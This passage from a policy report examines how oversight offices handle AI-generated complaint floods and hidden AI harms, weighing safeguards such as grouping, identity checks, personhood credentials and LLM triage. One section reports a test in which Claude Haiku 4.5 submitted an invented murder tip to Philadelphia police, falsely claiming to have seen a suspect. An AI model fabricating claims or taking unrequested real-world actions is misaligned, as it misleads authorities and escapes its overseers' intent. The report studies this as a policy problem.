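Complaints can also carry the public's prejudices into enforcement. Researchers outside Chicago found that residents were more likely to report food poisoning from restaurants serving Asian food than from those serving American food. Chicago's health department therefore left complaint inspections out of the data for its inspection forecasts, according to *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model* (2019). Altenburger and Ho (2019) show in *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement* that using consumer data to choose restaurants for inspection can disproportionately harm Asian businesses.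 Littwin (2016) accepts that complaints can inform rules and enforcement but warns that they are not a random sample.

### AI harms that victims cannot see

Even without a flood, complaints are likely to miss many harms from AI, because victims such as rejected job applicants may not know that software was involved. An applicant who suspects it might still need to compare her treatment with that of many others to discover discrimination, and she cannot obtain their records. Equinet's guide for European equality bodies, *How to use the AIA to investigate AI bias and discrimination* (2025), lists the "unintuitive and remote" nature of algorithmic discrimination as an open challenge.

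A second invented example, in which every complaint is honest, shows how this can mislead an authority. One company's chatbot overcharges 2,000 customers. All of them notice and 5% complain, which produces 100 complaints. Another company's hiring software wrongly rejects 50,000 applicants. Only 1% of them realise it, and 5% of those complain, which produces 25 complaints. The overcharging company receives four times as many complaints, although the hiring software harmed 25 times as many people.

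New York City has had a similar problem enforcing Local Law 144, which regulates AI tools used in hiring and promotion and requires employers to notify job candidates before using them. The city received only two complaints in two years, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's account of a state audit. City officials had checked 32 companies' published bias audits and found one problem, while state auditors who checked the same companies found at least 17 potential problems.

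The auditors found that officials had trouble detecting violations when employers concealed their use of AI, which often left applicants unaware of it, according to a newsletter from the state comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). Breaking the notice rule therefore also made complaints less likely. The city's handling of calls also contributed to the low total. Auditors made 12 test calls to the city's general helpline, and staff directed only three of them correctly. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", partly because of how the city handled complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

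Regulators can act on hidden discrimination. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) analyses 15 American civil enforcement actions over algorithms in insurance, employment, housing and other areas. But an authority that chose its targets by counting complaints would probably not start with a company whose victims did not know it had harmed them.

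Chatbots may widen this gap. They make it much easier to complain about a wrong charge or a closed account, but they cannot help people complain about harms they haven't noticed. As more people use chatbots, complaints about visible harms should grow faster than complaints about hidden ones, so the hidden harms will look smaller by comparison.

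## Safeguards and what they cost

Authorities can process floods faster or make complaints harder to submit. The hypothetical office from the triage example illustrates how many of the serious complaints missed during a flood each safeguard might recover. The office receives 1,000 complaints, 100 of them serious, and can fully review 200. Its screen flags 80% of the serious complaints and 10% of the others. Staff normally find 80 serious complaints, but only 15 after a flood adds 9,000 spurious ones.

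### Grouping near-identical texts

Software can group submissions with nearly identical wording, so that staff read only one from each group. Suppose the 9,000 spurious complaints collapse into 90 groups. There are then 990 items that are not serious (the original 900 plus the 90 groups), and the screen flags 99 of them. Together with the 80 serious complaints, that makes 179 items, which staff can review in full, finding all 80.

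This safeguard places no burden on complainants, but AI paraphrasing can undo it. The office has time for only 120 false alarms, so it starts to miss serious complaints once the flood forms more than 300 groups. Staff find 34 serious complaints if an LLM rewords the complaints so well that the software finds 3,000 groups, and 15 again if the software finds none.

Looser matching would catch more paraphrases, but it would also merge honest complaints that differ in one important detail. Grouping by allegation may work better. An LLM could extract the company, product, date and alleged violation from each complaint, and software could group complaints that match on all four. Filers could no longer avoid being grouped by rewording an accusation, though they still could by inventing new facts each time.

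Some people with serious complaints will use a campaign's template. If ten of the 100 do, and staff happen to read other complaints from those groups rather than theirs, the office finds 72 serious complaints instead of 80. Software can reduce this loss by showing staff any sentences that people added to the template. Grouping also saves less work when identical letters concern different cases, such as errors in different people's credit reports.

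### Identity checks

An identity check can be as simple as a code sent to an e-mail address or as strict as a scan of a passport. Suppose a check stops 95% of the spurious complaints but also deters 20% of genuine complainants. That leaves 450 spurious complaints, 80 serious ones and 720 other genuine ones. The screen flags 64 of the serious complaints and 117 others. Staff have time to review all of these, so the office finds 64 serious complaints.

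That is far better than 15, but without a flood the same check would reduce the number of serious complaints the office finds from 80 to 64. The check helps only if a flood exceeds about 800 spurious complaints, because in smaller floods the office would find more than 64 without it. An office that rarely faces floods would therefore do better to keep a strict check in reserve.

The calculation also assumes that people with serious complaints are no more likely to give up than anyone else. An employee reporting her own company has much more to fear from giving her name than a customer disputing a bill does. If the check deterred half the people with serious complaints, the office would find only 40.

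Some checks are easy to pass with stolen data. The lead generators in the net neutrality case used real people's names and addresses, so comparing them with a public database would not have exposed the fraud. Asking for a ZIP code, which specialists quoted by Planning Magazine recommend as a light form of verification, has the same weakness. A confirmation code is harder to get around only if it goes to an address the named person controls.

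The South Coast air district is considering human verification for all submissions. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner, told the magazine that such guardrails will discourage people from taking part.

### Personhood credentials

To stop one person from posing as thousands, a regulator only needs to know that each complaint comes from a different human being, but most identity checks reveal more than that. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that would prove the holder is a distinct human being without revealing their name.

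The proposal requires an issuer, such as a government, to give each person at most one credential. It also requires that the holder appear under a different pseudonym at each service, so that nobody can use the credential to connect her activities, even if the services and the issuer share their records.

A person might get a credential by showing the issuer her tax number, then store it on her phone. When she files a complaint, the phone sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The office learns that a real person is filing and sees her pseudonym. If she files again, it sees the same pseudonym and can count her complaints. Another authority would see a different pseudonym.

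The broadband industry's contractors would have needed millions of credentials to file their fake comments this way. But a credential does not show the holder's legal name, so a holder could still file under another person's name. It also does not show that a complaint is true. Criminals could buy or steal credentials, or deceive the issuer into giving one person several.

The credential reveals less about a person than showing a passport to every authority would, but the issuer still needs some proof of who the person is. People may also doubt the promise of anonymity and decide not to complain. The credential does not hide other traces, such as an internet address, and the details of a complaint may identify its author. Adler and colleagues also warn that a dishonest service could trick people into uploading identity documents by claiming that their credentials need renewal.

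Credentials would exclude some people. About 850 million people had no official identity document when the proposal appeared, and refugees may struggle to obtain or keep a credential. A hostile government could withhold credentials from its critics. Even if credentials were optional, officials might take complaints less seriously when they came without one.

Companies already sell similar products. World, formerly Worldcoin, introduced human verification for banks and AI agents in October 2026 (Singal, 2026, *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*). Its app is available in more than 150 countries, but its "Proof of Human" still requires a visit to an Orb, the company's eye-scanning device (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*). A complaint office that accepted only this proof would exclude anyone who could not reach an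 Orb or did not want a company to scan their eyes.

Credentials may be most useful for anonymous tips. The operators of a whistleblower channel could use them to limit how many reports each person sends without learning anyone's name, but still could not tell whether a sender worked for the company.

### A tip without a human author

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an AI model, submitted a tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). No person had written the tip or decided to send it. Anthropic, the model's developer, was testing the model by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages.

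Anthropic had told its Claude model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These instructions did not rule out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model wrote that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the scene, but the page contained no description of a suspect.

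The police learned of the tip in October, when Anthropic told them. They found it in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached investigators. They called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says the cases of this kind that the company has found had minimal real-world impact.

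This tip did little damage, but it shows that a false submission can be sent without anyone intending to deceive. Neither grouping submissions nor limiting filings would have caught it, because it was one original text. Laws against knowing forgery would be hard to apply because nobody knew the model was sending a tip. A spam filter may stop similar tips, but it could also block a frightened witness who writes just as vaguely.

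Adler and colleagues suggest letting people link AI agents to their personhood credentials. A service could then see that a real person was behind an agent, and suspend that person's credential if the agent misbehaved. This would give the person a reason to supervise the agent, but it would not stop the agent from inventing a tip. A police force would also have to reject any tip sent without a credential, including tips from witnesses who did not have one.

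### Limits on filing

A limit on complaints per person restrains a mass filer who uses her own name, but not 9,000 people who send one complaint each or a forger who uses 9,000 names. It can also exclude people who are unusually good at finding violations, such as Marcie Lipsitt, who reported inaccessible websites. EU privacy regulators cannot refuse complaints solely because one person has sent many.

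A separate queue is a milder option. The office could treat each person's first few complaints normally and give the rest to a small team that handles similar cases in batches. Mass filers would wait longer, even when their complaints were valid, but other people would not have to wait behind them.

A fee would make large floods expensive. At $5 per comment, the broadband industry's coalition would have paid more than $42 million for its fake net neutrality comments, about ten times what it spent on the whole campaign. But a company that wanted to hurt a rival could easily pay the fee for ten carefully written complaints.

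Small fees would mostly deter people with small losses. Someone who has lost $40 has little reason to pay $5 for a complaint that may bring no refund, and victims of small frauds already complain very rarely. The office could refund the fee for complaints made in good faith, but staff would have to judge good faith and complainants would still have to pay up front. EU privacy regulators generally could not charge a fee.

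Authorities can also limit the length of submissions. *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, a guide by the law firm CMS, suggests structured forms and reasonable word limits, and notes that organisations often do not have to answer every point. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026) gives an extreme example from Britain's Financial Ombudsman Service, where he is chief operating officer. Some paid representatives have used AI to produce more than 200 pages in response to a six-page provisional decision.

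Limiting the length of complaints would help the example office only a little during a flood. If a limit cut a full review from eight hours to six, staff could complete about 267 reviews instead of 200 and would find 20 serious complaints instead of 15. A strict limit could also exclude facts that matter in a complicated case, so staff should be able to ask for more information.

### Approaching the company first

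An authority can require people to complain to the company first, as the CFPB now asks people to do with errors in credit reports. The company may solve the problem, and if it does not, the authority can check its answer. However, an AI agent can write to the company, wait for the deadline and then file with the authority, so the rule may delay a flood without making it much smaller.

The rule that people must complain to the company first suits disputes about a charge or a locked account. It is dangerous for an employee, who would have to identify herself to the employer she is accusing. A researcher who told the company about a safety problem it was concealing would give it time to hide the evidence. Under the Texas AI act, telling the company first might also give it a legal defence.

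An office could exempt people who fear retaliation, but senders of spurious complaints could claim the exemption too. Exempting all complaints about certain subjects, such as safety and discrimination, would be simpler, and no one would have to explain their fears.

### Asking a sample of filers

An office that suspects forgery can ask a random sample of the supposed senders whether they wrote. Suppose it contacts 200 people, 160 reply and 48 of those (30%) say they did not write. The share of forgeries in the sample would be 24% if all 40 people who did not reply had really written, and 44% if none of them had. Allowing for chance would widen this range, but the office would know that forgery was a serious problem.

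The time required barely depends on the size of the flood, because a random sample of 200 is about as informative about 20 million submissions as about 20,000. At 15 minutes per person, a sample of that size would take 50 hours.

Getting replies is difficult. When the South Coast air district contacted 172 people, only five answered. Telephone calls and letters would probably raise the response rate but take longer. A forger who supplied his own e-mail addresses could confirm every message, so staff should use contact details from another source where the law allows it. They also need to be careful with sensitive complaints, because a letter might alert the complainant's employer or an abusive partner.

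A sample can show what share of a batch is forged, but not which submissions are forged. The office can use the result to decide whether to require confirmation from everyone in the batch. Discarding the whole batch would penalize the people who sent genuine submissions.

### Detecting AI-written text

Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints*, a guide for public agencies, lists signs that AI may have written a complaint, including very formal or legal language, repeated phrases, irrelevant laws and leftover placeholders such as "[insert information]". A placeholder is strong evidence, but formal language is weaker evidence because lawyers and anxious people also write that way. The guide says AI use does not matter if staff can understand the problem.

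If the example office rejected AI-written complaints, it would turn away many genuine ones. Suppose all 9,000 spurious complaints and a third of the genuine ones are AI-written. Harris reports that in one small sample at the Financial Ombudsman Service, AI seemed to have written or heavily assisted up to a third of the responses to initial assessments. Suppose also that a detector catches 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly flags 5% of human-written ones.

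If the office discards everything the detector flags, it removes 8,100 spurious complaints but also a third of the genuine ones. Staff then find about 52 serious complaints, compared with 64 under the identity check. Nine in ten of the people whose genuine complaints are discarded used AI. Harris writes that AI can help vulnerable people, including those with language barriers or neurodevelopmental conditions, explain what happened. The office would therefore discard complaints from some of the people who most need its help.

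The office could instead ask for a clearer account. The Western Australian ombudsman has added "Tell us what happened in your own words" to the top of its complaint form. It also suggests a prompt that agencies can give to people who want to use AI, which tells the AI to write a simple complaint in the person's own voice. If the text is still unclear, staff can telephone the person. Asking for clarification works well when individual complaints are confused, but it takes too long for thousands. An AI agent could also answer a written question as easily as it wrote the complaint.

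### Letting AI sort complaints

The example office would need to cut its screen's false-alarm rate from 10% to about 1.2% to find all 80 serious complaints during the flood. An LLM that checks each complaint for specific facts might come closer to that rate than a simpler screen, but it might also react to how people write.

Priest (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Remedy*, tested this using complaints from the CFPB's public database. Two LLMs, instructed to preserve every fact, each rewrote every complaint in 36 styles, which combined two age groups, two levels of education, three social classes and three kinds of place. The main test covered 1,000 complaints, which yielded 72,000 rewritten versions.

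Three AI systems then decided whether each version deserved money, another remedy or nothing. Two were OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5-mini. The third, Jev, gives a probability for each outcome, and Priest converted those probabilities into decisions about money.

Complaints written in styles associated with older, better-educated and richer people received slightly more generous remedies, but the share awarded money never differed by more than half a percentage point between groups. Changing the facts of a complaint from the customer's own mistake to a documented bank error had at least 49 times the effect of the largest style gap in the same system.

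Decisions on individual complaints were less stable:

| System | Chance that two versions of a complaint got different decisions about money | Complaints on which the 36 versions did not all get the same decision about money |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.8% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 6.3% | 22.9% |
| Jev | 2.6–3.3% | 10.0–12.6% |

If GPT-4o-mini decided 10,000 complaints, rewording each one once would change about 380 decisions about money. That is a large number given that the model awarded money in only 8.6% of cases, or about 860 in 10,000.

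Some rewrites changed facts by accident. Two other LLMs checked a sample, and one flagged material changes in 3.3% of the versions and the other in 11.7%. These changes probably do not explain most of the instability, because GPT-4o-mini gave different decisions 4.7% of the time among versions that passed the check, compared with 5.0% among all versions of the same complaints.

Priest also tried rewriting every complaint in one plain, polite style before the decision. This cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its social class gap by 87%, but it reversed two of Jev's gaps. Decisions on individual complaints did not become clearly more stable. An office adopting this fix would therefore have to test it on its own system.

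For about one complaint in seven, GPT-4o-mini awarded money for some of the complaint's 36 versions and refused it for others. The study tested remedies, not the order in which staff read complaints, and newer models may be more consistent. However, a triage system that was equally sensitive to wording would give a mass filer, who can use an LLM to send all 36 versions, an advantage over an honest person, who usually sends one. Grouping complaints by allegation and deciding each group once would reduce this advantage.

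The European Ombudsman avoids the problem by leaving these choices to its staff. According to its *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025), staff may use the office's AI tool to edit drafts, research laws and summarise long documents, but not to decide cases, judge whether complaints are admissible or prioritise them. The office received only about 14 complaints per working day in 2025, so people can still read them all, which the CFPB's staff could not do. Even a summary can affect priorities if it omits the most important detail, which is one reason the office requires staff to check the tool's output.

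A larger office could let AI rank complaints but not close them. It would still need to know which serious complaints the AI ranked too low, and random checks are a slow way to find out. In the flooded example, 20 of the 8,930 complaints that the screen does not flag are serious. If staff read 100 of those 8,930 at random, they have about a 20% chance of finding a serious one. They would learn more by adding invented serious complaints in different writing styles and counting how many the AI flagged.

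### Complaints as evidence

An office can make floods less rewarding by treating complaints as evidence rather than votes. One detailed complaint could then be enough to open an investigation, and 10,000 copies of it would add nothing. Complaints about separate incidents would still count, because they can reveal a pattern, as allegations against Chicago police officers did. Staff would have to judge which incidents were really separate, which is harder than counting submissions.

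Campaign groups would lose an easy way to show that many people care about a problem. Officials might also underestimate widespread distress that few people had documented well. A survey could supply the missing information, but it would cost money and take time.

### An office with 20 investigators

Suppose an AI oversight office receives 4,000 complaints a year, four times as many as the office in the example, and 400 of them are serious. It uses the same screen. AI cases often require technical tests, so each investigator can complete only 40 full reviews a year. A flood then adds 36,000 spurious complaints, which grouping can reduce to 360. The table shows how many serious complaints the office finds if all 20 investigators review complaints, and how many it finds if it reserves six of them for own-initiative investigations.

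| Investigators reviewing complaints | Normal year | Flood | Flood with grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 | 320 | 60 | 320 |
| 14, with six reserved | 264 | 42 | 250 |

Reserving six investigators for their own cases causes the office to miss 56 serious complaints it could have found in a normal year, but only 18 in a flood if complaints are not grouped. Most flagged complaints in such a flood are spurious, so each investigator finds about three serious ones a year instead of 19. Moving investigators from their own cases to the complaint queue therefore helps least during a flood, when the pressure to move them is probably greatest.

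The six staff could test hiring software that rejects people without their knowledge, or check whether a developer carried out the safety evaluations it declared. Some of these investigations will find nothing, and people with serious complaints will wait longer while the six work on them. The law also needs to be flexible enough to let the office leave some complaints without a full review. Requiring the head of the office to publish a reason before reassigning the six would protect them, but it would also slow the response to a real emergency.

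Grouping should be permanent, since it finds far more of the serious complaints during the flood than moving the six investigators would. The office could use a simple e-mail code in normal times and stricter identity checks only during a large flood. That would keep the form open to most people, but the first wave of a flood would get through before staff reacted.

Reports from insiders need a separate queue without identity checks, because a flood is most likely to hide a violation that only one person reports. Outsiders will sometimes pretend to be employees, so one of the 14 investigators might spend much of the year on that queue and have less time for the public's complaints. For ordinary account and billing problems, the office could require people to contact the company first, though some would give up.

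The office should also publish how it uses complaints. A yearly report could give the number of submissions before and after grouping, the share from the largest filers, and the number of investigations that began with complaints, insider reports or the office's own research. The office should record why staff closed cases, so that auditors can check whether similar complaints got the same treatment. Reporting and record-keeping take staff time, and publishing the screen's exact criteria would help organisers write complaints that pass it. The office could show those criteria only to an independent auditor, but the public would then have to trust the auditor.

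Publishing the complaints themselves would let outsiders look for copied text, as a blogger and several researchers did with complaints to the FCC and the CFPB. But complaints about chatbots can include private conversations and details of mental illness, and removing names may not hide who wrote them. The office could publish only the complaints that people agree to share, though these may not be typical of the rest.
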